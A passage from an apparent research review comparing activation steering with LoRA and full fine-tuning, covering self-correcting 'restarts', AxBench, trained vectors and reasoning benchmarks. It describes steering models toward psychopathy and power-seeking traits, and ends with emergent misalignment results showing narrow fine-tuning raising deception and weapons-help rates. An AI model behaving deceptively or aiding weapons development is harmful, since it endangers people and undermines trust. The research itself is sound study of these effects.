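| SAE steering, 26 selected latents set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| SAE steering, 26 random latents set to zero | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| SAE steering, with a self-monitoring prompt | 31.7% | 14.8% |

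The 26 latents were selected because their activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting them to zero cut recoveries from about 185 to about 137, out of nearly 4,900 answers in each condition. Setting random latents with similar activity to zero had no such effect, so the selected ones probably contribute to restarts. Only about half of them were clearly more active in off-topic text, and almost three quarters as many recoveries still happened with all 26 set to zero, so they don't form a simple detector of such text. A repeat on 20 new questions also found fewer recoveries, between 7 and 9 compared with 12, but these counts are too small to add much evidence.

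The self-monitoring prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was going off topic. It made restarts about four times as common, but the share that improved the answer stayed at roughly half. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the prompt may simply make phrases such as "wait" more likely.

Restarts need a moderate amount of steering, because weak steering leaves nothing to correct and strong steering makes the text too incoherent to recover. When McKenzie and colleagues applied the same ten strengths to every latent, recoveries peaked at 1.0 per cent of answers, at a strength slightly below the calibrated average. Each strength had only about 226 answers, so that peak represents two or three recoveries. The rise and fall is plausible, but the experiment gives little evidence of where the peak lies.

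### What triggers a restart, and what keeps the answer on topic

A model could restart because an internal process detects the steering, or because the text so far doesn't answer the question. To test these explanations separately, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had Llama 3.3 70B continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent when it answered the same questions under steering. About 95 per cent of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and continued steering makes a restart less likely to improve the answer.

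Steering may reduce restarts less than these figures suggest. McKenzie and colleagues used only questions that had produced long off-topic answers, which excluded questions where the steered model had corrected itself early. In the main experiment, the steered model restarted 7.4 per cent of the time, within the range for the unsteered model.

After a restart, the model has to stay on topic while the steering continues. The corrected text alone might be enough to keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 episodes, scoring only the continuation in three conditions:

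- With steering and no earlier text to build on, the average score was 8.7.
- When steering began after an on-topic passage of matching length, written without steering, the score was 30.4.
- When the model continued from its own correction under steering, the score was 54.5.

An on-topic passage accounts for a little under half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction may help more than an ordinary passage does, or that the restart may activate other processes in the model. Selection could also explain part of the difference. McKenzie and colleagues refer to the 447 episodes by their term for successful recoveries. If all of them improved, the third condition contains only continuations that turned out well, while the second contains both good and bad ones.

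Training can make restarts more frequent without making them more effective. McKenzie and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on invented answers that go off topic, acknowledge the mistake and start again. They trained only on the correction, so that the model wouldn't learn to go off topic. These examples made up between 10 and 90 per cent of the training data, depending on the version, and normal answers made up the rest. After the steering strength was recalibrated for each version, models trained on more of these examples restarted more often, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The team did not steer the model during training, and doing so might have produced a different result.

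### How much of a ceiling could resistance explain?

Whether counteraction within a pass can cause a ceiling depends on how it grows with α. The table shows how much steering would remain under three hypothetical rules for the amount that later layers remove.

| Strength α | They remove up to 2 units | They remove half | They remove everything above 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
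| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 16 | 14 | 8 | 3 |

Activation plateaus resemble the rule in which later layers remove up to 2 units. They raise the strength at which steering begins to work, but don't limit the effect of a stronger vector. If the decay that Hahami and colleagues found has the same rate at every strength, it removes a fixed share, and an experimenter can compensate by increasing α. A ceiling appears only if later layers remove everything above some level. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theorem rules this out at extreme strengths, but a ceiling could still exist at moderate ones. Measuring the projection that remains at the last layer for a series of strengths would test this.

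Plateaus may not explain why weak steering often has no visible effect. Xu and colleagues' preference curves had no flat stretch at the start. The plateau experiments also mostly change the activation at one token in an early layer, while steering usually acts on every token near the middle of the model, where fewer layers remain to restore the activation.

Stable regions could produce a second flat stretch once steering has moved the activation into the region for the target behaviour. The model should then behave much as it does on ordinary examples of that behaviour, so stable regions could explain a curve that levels off near the full behaviour, but not one that levels off well below it.

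Explicit restarts are too rare to lower an average score much. Suppose steering brings every answer to 80 out of 100 on some trait, and each recovery returns an answer to 0. If 3.8 per cent of answers recover, as in Llama 3.3 70B, the average falls by 3 points. With the self-monitoring prompt, it falls by about 12. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Bas and Novak, and also Louapre, saw scores fall back, it falls by less than 1 point. Restarts also become less common at high steering strengths, where those scores fell most.

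These rates may overstate how often models recover from the kinds of steering that experimenters normally use. McKenzie and colleagues steered only towards irrelevant topics, and left out many abstract latents because models rarely recover from them. For Llama 3.3 70B and the largest Gemma model, they also chose a layer at which recovery was easier to detect. A model steered to be formal or to flatter the user can still answer the question, so the text may contain nothing that would trigger a restart.

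However, a model may drift back to the question without announcing it, and the main judge would miss this. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual recovery, but it was unreliable. A human rater gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to a sample of answers that this judge had scored 8 or higher. The amount of unannounced correction is therefore unknown. Scoring the beginning and end of each answer separately, and checking those scores against human ratings, would show whether the effect of steering fades over the course of an answer.

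## Can a steering vector achieve as much as fine-tuning?

Researchers can judge how low the ceiling on steering is by comparing it with fine-tuning. If both methods target the same behaviour in the same model, the gap between their scores shows how far steering falls short. The gap varies widely between studies. In some, a steering vector achieves less than half as much as LoRA, and in others it matches full fine-tuning. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers found the vector.

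### Five hundred concepts on two models

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, used one task to compare steering, fine-tuning and prompting. A model receives an ordinary instruction and has to answer it while also working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The 500 concepts come from automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. The models are the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, each steered at two different layers. For each concept, the procedure runs as follows:

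1. GPT-4o mini writes 72 answers that include the concept, and the Gemma model writes 72 ordinary answers.
2. Each steering method uses these examples to find or select a vector. The fine-tuning methods train only on the 72 answers with the concept.
3. The steered model answers ten new instructions at 14 different strengths.
4. A judge gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, the measure that Louapre also used.
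5. Five of the instructions determine the best strength for that concept, and the other five provide the reported score.

For prompting, a language model writes a request to include the concept, which goes in front of the instruction. These are the average overall scores, out of 2:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
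| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.71 | – | – | 0.68 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Prompting and every form of fine-tuning beat every steering method on average. Only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, came close. It trains a single direction both to recognise the concept in an activation and to produce the concept when added. On the smaller model, it was competitive with prompting, at least at layer 10. On the larger model, prompting's score rose to about 1.07 while ReFT-r1's did not improve, although ReFT-r1 still scored slightly higher than LoRA at layer 20.

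LoReFT falls between steering and fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, but it learns a low-rank change to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. Unlike a steering vector, that change depends on the input.

The fine-tuned models are a weak comparison here. LoRA averages 0.62 out of 2, well below prompting, and 72 examples may be too few for it to perform at its best. The full fine-tuning results cover only the smaller model and the first 20 concepts. The results table also omits the unsteered model, so we cannot calculate how much of the gap steering recovers.

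The same experiment shows that a direction can detect a concept reliably but be weak at producing it, which is a risk for researchers who choose steering vectors by how well they detect concepts. Wu and colleagues measured detection as the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Difference of means, the linear probe (a simple classifier) and ReFT-r1 all reached about 0.94, with no significant difference between them. As steering vectors, they scored 0.24, 0.10 and 0.54.

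In AxBench, raising the steering strength always lowered the score for following the instruction. The concept score rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising at the later layers. The judge was the same for all layers, so the choice of layer, as well as the scoring rule, affects whether a dose-response curve eventually falls.

### Choosing better SAE latents

A poor score for an SAE latent can mean that the latent steers badly, or that its description is wrong. If a latent labelled "baseball" actually tracks sports in general, setting it to a high value will produce the wrong text however well it works. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from people. Their method has four steps:

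1. Take posts from a Stack Exchange forum, where users tag each post with its topics. They used 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law.
2. For every latent, measure the share of a post's tokens on which it is active.
3. Use that share to predict each tag, and score the predictions against the tags that users chose.
4. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seem to have little influence on the output, then keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

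Jørgensen and Hansen then set each chosen latent in Gemma 2 9B to 20 different values and scored the answers with AxBench's rules. On several forums, the average overall score was about as high as AxBench's LoRA score, but prompting still did better. When they steered with 100 random latents and kept the original descriptions, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so the improvement came from the new selection and labels.

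The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not train LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, which suggests that the new concepts are easier and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Their method also picks the concepts for which a good latent exists, so the results don't show how well an SAE would do on a concept someone else chose, which is what a user would normally need.

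A more secure result is that steering with the selected latents nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone, for the same concepts. Most of the remaining difference in the overall score must then come from instruction following and fluency. The latents can evidently produce the concept about as well as a prompt can, but they damage the rest of the answer more, so their usable ceiling limits them. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as controlled damage and doubt that it suits production systems.

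### The method of finding the vector matters more than its form

A steering vector and LoRA differ in form, since only LoRA's addition depends on the input. In most comparisons, researchers also compute the vector by simple averaging but train LoRA. To separate these two differences, Xu and colleagues compared a difference-of-means vector, a vector trained on example answers, and LoRA trained in the same way, all applied at a single layer.

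In the table, the psychopathy task is a classification task with a 50 per cent baseline, and a judge scores power-seeking from 0 to 4. The AxBench rows show the concept score and the overall score for ten concepts. The last two columns show the gap recovered, with LoRA as the target.

| Model and task | Unsteered | Difference of means | Trained vector | LoRA | Gap recovered, difference of means | Gap recovered, trained vector |
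|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, psychopathy | 50% | 53% | 97% | 100% | 6% | 94% |
| Gemma 2 9B, power-seeking | 1.87 | 2.95 | 3.30 | 3.41 | 70% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AxBench concept | 0.48 | 1.16 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 53% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AxBench overall | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 55% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, psychopathy | 50% | 55% | 97% | 99% | 10% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, power-seeking | 2.24 | 3.17 | 3.58 | 3.05 | 115% | 165% |
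| Qwen2.5 7B, AxBench concept | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.58 | 1.49 | 48% | 108% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AxBench overall | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.32 | 62% | 131% |

On Gemma's psychopathy task, a steering vector computed as a difference of means has almost no effect, but a trained vector with the same form and number of adjustable values achieves almost as much as LoRA. An experimenter who had tried only the difference of means could easily have concluded that steering cannot exceed 53 per cent. In the other rows, the trained vector recovers at least 93 per cent of the gap.

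The training objective also matters. Ordinary training raises the probability of the desired answers. Xu and colleagues' alternative trains on both the desired answer and its opposite, so that the model keeps writing valid answers of either kind, and adds a penalty until the desired one is ahead by a set margin. With this objective, the vector's overall AxBench score on Gemma rose from 1.45 to 1.65 and LoRA's from 1.52 to 1.64, leaving them almost equal. Qwen's LoRA score for power-seeking rose from 3.05 to 3.59, so the 165 per cent in the table reflects a poorly trained LoRA more than an exceptional vector.

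Some of these differences are small. The AxBench scores are based on 80 answers, from eight test questions for each of ten concepts. The 0.06 gap between the trained vector and LoRA on Gemma's concept score therefore amounts to about five points across all the answers. On the psychopathy task, LoRA is at the top of the scale, which could hide a larger advantage. The LoRA in this comparison also acts at only one layer, whereas LoRA often changes many layers in normal use.

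The absolute scores can't be compared with those from AxBench itself. Wu and colleagues reported a score of 0.32 for difference of means on the same model at the same layer, which is lower than the 0.50 that Xu and colleagues report with no steering. LoRA scored 0.60 in Wu and colleagues' paper and 1.52 in Xu and colleagues' paper. The ten concepts Xu and colleagues used are probably much easier than AxBench's full 500, and the training set-ups may also differ.

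Training a vector does not guarantee a good result. Another trained vector in AxBench, learned directly from the 72 example answers, averaged only 0.03. Wu and colleagues scaled their other learned directions to length one but left this vector's length free, then multiplied it by a steering strength as usual. The strengths they tried may therefore have been far from the best one for this vector.

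### Learning to reason with a vector at every layer

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) trained steering interventions on the outputs of a model's blocks at several layers. They came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with 0.04 per cent as many trained parameters. The experiments don't show whether the gain came from steering at several layers or from the new position, the block output. The paper's theory treats a weight change as a shift in activations, an approximation that may fail when the change is large.

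In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether training steering vectors could replace reinforcement learning on all of a model's weights as a way to improve reasoning. They added one vector at the end of every layer, set the vectors to zero and froze the rest of the model. The model then attempted maths problems, and training adjusted the vectors to make correct answers more likely. Llama 3.1 8B needs 32 of these vectors, which contain about 131,000 numbers in total. The researchers compared the vectors with the same training on all the weights, which was the target to match, and with LoRA at rank 4.

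GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. Each score is the percentage of correct answers across eight attempts at each of 500 problems.

| Model and benchmark | Base | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered, vectors | Gap recovered, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 | 88% | 98% |
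| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 92% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 | 116% | 121% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 88% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 | 80% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 | 92% | 90% |

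Vectors recovered between 80 and 116 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning. They fell 5 to 7 points short for the maths version of Qwen on both benchmarks and for the base version of Llama. Sinii and colleagues write that LoRA always closes this gap, and attribute this to its finer control over what it adds to each activation. LoRA nearly closes the gap for the maths version of Qwen, but is still 3 points short for Llama on MATH. Where vectors or LoRA beat full fine-tuning, this may be because the team tried too narrow a range of training settings to get the best results from full fine-tuning.

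The models were also tested on the benchmark they had not been trained on. After training on GSM8K, steering vectors scored higher than full fine-tuning on MATH in three of the four models, but after training on MATH, they scored lower than full fine-tuning on GSM8K in three of the four. A small intervention may be less likely to overfit to easy problems, but two datasets are too few to establish that.

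Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. An answer counted only if the model put it inside a particular formatting command. Llama 3.1 8B solved 1 per cent of GSM8K problems before training and its instruction-tuned version solved 66 per cent, which suggests that the base model often failed to present an answer in the required form. A vector can easily learn a format, and this inflates the gap recovered for models that start near zero.

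A follow-up by the same group, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used six harder maths benchmarks and also trained single vectors at one layer at a time. These are the mean scores:

| Condition | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, sampling each token at random from its probabilities | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Base model, always taking the most probable token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One vector (layer 16 in Qwen, layer 9 in Llama) | 40.1 | 24.7 |
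| Vectors at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

When the gain is measured from the base model with random sampling, vectors at every layer recovered 97 per cent of it in Qwen and 96 per cent in Llama. No single vector recovered as much, though the ones in the table recovered about 88 per cent. But in Qwen, a single vector at layer 23 or 24 recovered only about 21 per cent, which *Small Vectors, Big Effects* traces to the normalisation step in layer 25.

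The result for Llama depends heavily on the baseline. Taking the most probable token each time lifts the base model from 11.7 to 21.5 without any training, which is two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Measured from 21.5, vectors at every layer recovered 88 per cent of the remaining gain and the single vector recovered 65 per cent. Much of Llama's improvement from training therefore came from making the model less random.

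In Qwen, a vector at the last layer recovered about half of the gain over random sampling, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt instead of using the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's effect. The base model could already solve those problems but tended to start its answers badly.

### The same test on image and video models

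If steering vectors can replace reinforcement learning only because maths models can already do the maths, the vectors should do worse when training adds something new. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. They worked with image and video generators, which use transformers but are not language models. Other teams had already trained these models with reinforcement learning, for instance to write requested words legibly in a picture, draw the right objects or score well on a model of human taste.

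Meral and colleagues froze each original model and fitted steering vectors to make its predictions match those of the improved version. The vectors are the same for every prompt and every part of the image, but can differ between early and late stages of generation. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they contain about 289,000 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA trained with reinforcement learning. The vectors recovered 90 to 96 per cent of the gain in six image models, and 90 and 112 per cent in two video models.

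Averaged vectors did much worse than fitted ones, as they had on Gemma's psychopathy task. The average difference between the improved and original models' activations recovered 59 to 79 per cent of the gain on the human-preference scores, but only 21 per cent for legible text and 12 per cent for drawing the right objects. For legible text, the useful part of the fitted vectors was almost entirely at right angles to the averaged ones, since removing everything that pointed along the averages left 96 per cent of the gain.

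One fixed vector can help a model write a different word in every picture, even though the vector contains no information about the word. That information has to come from the frozen model. In this architecture, the parts of the image receive information from the prompt's text through attention, and the vectors change the information they receive. When Meral and colleagues restored the original text information at that point, about four-fifths of the gain in legible text disappeared. The models improved by reinforcement learning lost a similar share of their gain.

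The team then compared the vectors with a LoRA that had the same number of parameters and was trained on the same samples. They did this for seven of the eight models that had gone through reinforcement learning. Six comparisons showed no clear difference. In the seventh, on a video model, the LoRA recovered 70 per cent of the gain, while the vectors recovered 112 per cent.

DreamBooth is a supervised fine-tuning method that teaches an image model a new subject from a few pictures. Meral and colleagues fitted vectors to DreamBooth versions of the models for subjects that the original models could not draw. The vectors recovered 68 to 83 per cent of the gain in likeness for six fictional people, and 73 to 95 per cent for four other subjects. This time the LoRA of equal size recovered more. The vectors captured a new subject's coarse appearance better than its details.

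### Does the skill have to be there already?

These results fit the rule that a vector is enough when the model already has the skill, and fails when training has to add knowledge. Sinii and colleagues adopt a version of this rule as a working assumption, that a vector can only amplify what the network already contains. Under that assumption, any success with a vector implies that the skill was already there, so the success can't be evidence for the assumption. Testing the rule requires separate evidence that the model already had the skill.

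Qwen's accuracy rose when researchers gave it only the word "To". Meral and colleagues retested the original image model on 146 prompts that it had failed on three attempts. It succeeded on the fourth attempt 15 per cent of the time, so the skill was present but unreliable. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 79 per cent, and steering vectors recovered 98 per cent of that gain.

The contrast with DreamBooth is harder to interpret, because DreamBooth differs from reinforcement learning in both training method and content. The vector could fall short because supervised training makes changes it can't reproduce, or because the model lacks the knowledge being taught. Xu and colleagues used supervised training on traits and concepts that Gemma could already express, and the vector recovered at least 93 per cent of LoRA's gain. This suggests that missing knowledge is the likelier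 cause of the DreamBooth shortfall, although the evidence comes from two very different kinds of model.

With DreamBooth, however, the vectors recovered 68 to 95 per cent of the gain, so "fails" is too strong a word. They did carry information about faces and objects the model had never drawn. But a single new subject may be an unusually easy case, because the same face belongs in every picture and a fixed vector can supply it. Teaching a language model the birthdays of a hundred invented people would be much harder. LoRA can add something different for each name, while a fixed vector adds the same thing every time. The vector could make "14 March" more likely in every answer, but it could match names to dates only if later layers turned the same addition into a different date for each name.

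A vector can also fall short when the model already has the skill, because it still has to bring out that skill from the layers where it acts. Llama can imitate public figures when prompted, but Bas and Novak's difference-of-means vectors brought out little of that knowledge. A trained vector might do better, since training made a large difference on Gemma's psychopathy task, but they did not test one. In the maths experiments, the version of Qwen with specialised maths training should have had the most skill to amplify, yet its vectors recovered 88 per cent of the gain on each benchmark. The general version's vectors recovered a larger share, though its gain probably included more formatting.

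None of these studies trained a vector to teach a language model new facts. An experiment could give a vector and a LoRA of equal size the same training on facts about invented people, increasing the number of people from one to several hundred. Repeating the comparison with facts that the model already knows but rarely mentions would separate the effect of new knowledge from the effect of the training method. If the rule is right, the two methods should perform equally well on the known facts, but the vector should fall further behind the LoRA as the number of invented people grows.

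## How much fine-tuning does it take to reach the full behaviour?

So far, fine-tuning has been the target for steering to match, but it can also fall short of the full behaviour. Its dose has four parts: the number of examples, the number of training steps, the rank of the update, and the quality of the demonstrations (the answers the model learns to imitate). If one part is too low, it can cause a ceiling that increasing the others won't remove.

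### How much a low-rank update can hold

In a LoRA update of rank 8, the matrix A reduces the activation to eight numbers, and B uses those numbers to mix eight fixed directions. What LoRA adds therefore depends on the input only through those eight numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, while the full matrix has 256 times as many.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) gives a way to estimate how much such an update can store. It cites earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per parameter, and notes that text usually takes about one bit per token to memorise. By that estimate, the rank 8 update to one matrix could memorise about 131,000 tokens. LoRA applied to every layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 2.7 million parameters per unit of rank, so at rank 8 it could memorise roughly 44 million tokens. A model can learn a pattern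 without storing every example of it, so a low rank may be enough for much larger datasets.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on code and maths, either by continued pre-training on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or by instruction tuning on much smaller sets of questions and answers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, a programming test, and GSM8K, a maths test.

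| Training data | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text (20 billion tokens) | – | – | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Maths, raw text (up to 20 billion tokens) | – | – | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Code, questions and answers (73 million tokens) | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Maths, questions and answers (103 million tokens) | – | 62.4 | 63.4 | 64.2 |

The scores for ranks 16 and 64 come from the fourth pass through the data, and the others are the best scores for each method. On raw code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match the score full fine-tuning reached after 4 billion. On raw maths text, LoRA's best score was below the 22.4 per cent that full fine-tuning reached after 4 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues found that the weight update from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update, which may explain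 part of the gap.

Thinking Machines reached a more favourable conclusion after training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512. At high ranks, the loss (the model's prediction error) fell along the same curve as in full fine-tuning. At low ranks, it followed that curve at first, then fell more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Running out of capacity therefore made learning less efficient but did not set a fixed minimum for the loss.

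The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. By the two-bit estimate, even a rank-256 adapter can store less than 1.5 billion bits, so both studies imply that it would fall short of full fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues also trained on a general mix of instructions, where even low ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality.

The result for code questions is harder to reconcile. A rank 64 update can store more than 300 million bits, over four times the amount needed to memorise 73 million tokens, yet the model trained with it solved 8 percentage points fewer problems than the fully fine-tuned one. Biderman and colleagues had applied LoRA to every layer and tuned its learning rate (the size of each training step), so a poor set-up is an unlikely cause. The results may differ because Thinking Machines' supervised experiments measured loss, whereas HumanEval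 counts programs that pass every test, and a slightly worse prediction can break a program.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers, who work at the AI infrastructure company Baseten, used 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA at rank 64 recovered a median of 98 per cent of its improvement. Raising the rank from 8 to 64 lowered the loss by 0.006 to 0.010 nats, so the model gave the average correct token up to 1 per cent more probability. Raising it again to 128 changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats.

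Full fine-tuning's small advantage in loss did not carry over to the tasks, where an LLM judge scored LoRA's answers as high or higher. The customers' data may be unusually easy to learn from, because a model had revised every example until it passed the same evaluation that later scored the results.

LoRA can also fall short because of which parts of the model it is applied to. Thinking Machines found that LoRA on the attention blocks alone did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward blocks alone, even with about the same number of parameters (0.25 and 0.24 billion). An experiment that uses the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning will put at least one of them at a disadvantage. The best rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning in Thinking Machines' experiments and about 33 times in Baseten's.

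Even with careful tuning, LoRA sometimes trails full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes work from 2022 that used a shared training procedure, separate data for choosing the best model, and 10 to 20 repeats. LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), LoRA reached the same stage of a reasoning curriculum as full fine-tuning, but took 1.56 times as many steps at rank 8 and 1.13 times as many at rank 64. That comparison used one run per method on a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

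Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity. In Thinking Machines' maths experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Each attempt at a problem earns one reward, which carries about one bit of information, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits. A rank 1 update to Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. This also helps explain why Sinii and colleagues' steering vectors recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning.

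LoRA is therefore most likely to match full fine-tuning when it is applied to the feed-forward blocks, has its own learning rate, and is trained on rewards or a modest set of demonstrations. It does worse than full fine-tuning on billions of tokens of new material, and sometimes on smaller datasets when the rank is low and the task is hard.

### More examples or more passes

O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of examples separately from the number of passes through them (epochs). Raising the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000, with one pass through each set, lowered the loss on new data by about 20 per cent on one task and 8 per cent on another. The reductions were similar for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Fresh examples also helped more than repetition. When the total number of examples processed was the same, making fewer passes over 10,000 examples instead of more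 passes over 5,000 lowered the loss by an average of 16 per cent.

With 5,000 examples, the loss on new data was lowest after about two passes and then rose. After eight passes, it had risen by 40 to 120 per cent on the harder tasks. The judge's scores for the trained task, however, held steady or improved. An experimenter who looked only at the loss would therefore conclude that the model had passed its peak, even though its task scores had not fallen.

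Those extra passes made the model worse at following general instructions. Qwen3 8B scored 78 per cent on a test of this ability before training. After full fine-tuning on a customer-support task, it scored 73 per cent at two passes and 34 per cent at eight. The loss was about as large with LoRA. As with steering, the usable ceiling depends on how much damage to other behaviour the experimenter will accept.

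Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA preserved more of the original model's abilities, especially after training on code. After instruction tuning on code, the average score on three tests of language and reasoning was 50.9 per cent with LoRA at rank 64 and 41.4 per cent with full fine-tuning. LoRA had also learned less of the target task, which could explain the difference. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares models that fit the new task equally well, and those trained with LoRA still lost less of their earlier ability. At high learning rates, though, they could lose more.

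A higher rank can also require more examples. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes what a given rank can express from how much data it takes to find a good update. One bound that it cites, for a variant of LoRA, grows with

√(rank × width of the matrix ÷ number of examples)

Doubling the rank therefore requires twice as many examples to keep the bound the same. The bound is an upper limit on the error, not a prediction of it, but it suggests why raising the rank may not help when data is scarce.

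### Changing the dose after training

An experimenter can also adjust the strength of fine-tuning after it has finished. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the adjusted weights are

W = W₀ + λ(W₁ − W₀)

The factor λ scales the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights, so λ = 0 gives the original model and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. A value of 0.5 applies half the difference, 2 applies double the difference, and a negative value applies it in reverse. Fierro and Roger (2025) study this kind of scaling as a way of steering models.

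For a given input, the change in output is proportional to λ within one linear layer but not across several, because later layers receive activations that earlier layers have already altered. Suppose two successive layers each multiply some quantity by 1 + 0.5λ. The combined factor is 2.25 at λ = 1 and 4 at λ = 2, so doubling λ raises the change from 1.25 to 3. Normalisation and the limit on probabilities can still make the behaviour level off. Training selected the weights at λ = 1 and did not evaluate the model at higher values.

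Changing LoRA's scaling constant before training is different from scaling the finished update, because training can compensate for the change. O'Neill and colleagues halved and doubled the constant, retraining the model each time, and the loss rose by no more than about 0.008 nats. That result can't be used to predict the effect of doubling the finished update.

### Misbehaviour that spreads only part of the way

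Fine-tuning can also teach a model a behaviour that the training examples never show directly. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it misbehave on questions about other topics. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

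Domingues and colleagues used LoRA at rank 32 to train eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, with one pass through the data. They tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour and removed test questions from the same domain as the training data. For each kind, they measured

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

The table gives the gap recovered for each model, averaged over the datasets, where full recovery means misbehaviour in every answer. The last column gives the change in the share of coherent answers, in percentage points.

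| Model | Average of eight behaviours | Deception | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Change in coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 56.5% | 64.1% | 17.6% | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.6% | 44.6% | 8.0% | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 23.6% | 40.8% | 3.6% | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.0% | 58.7% | 3.5% | −14.2 |
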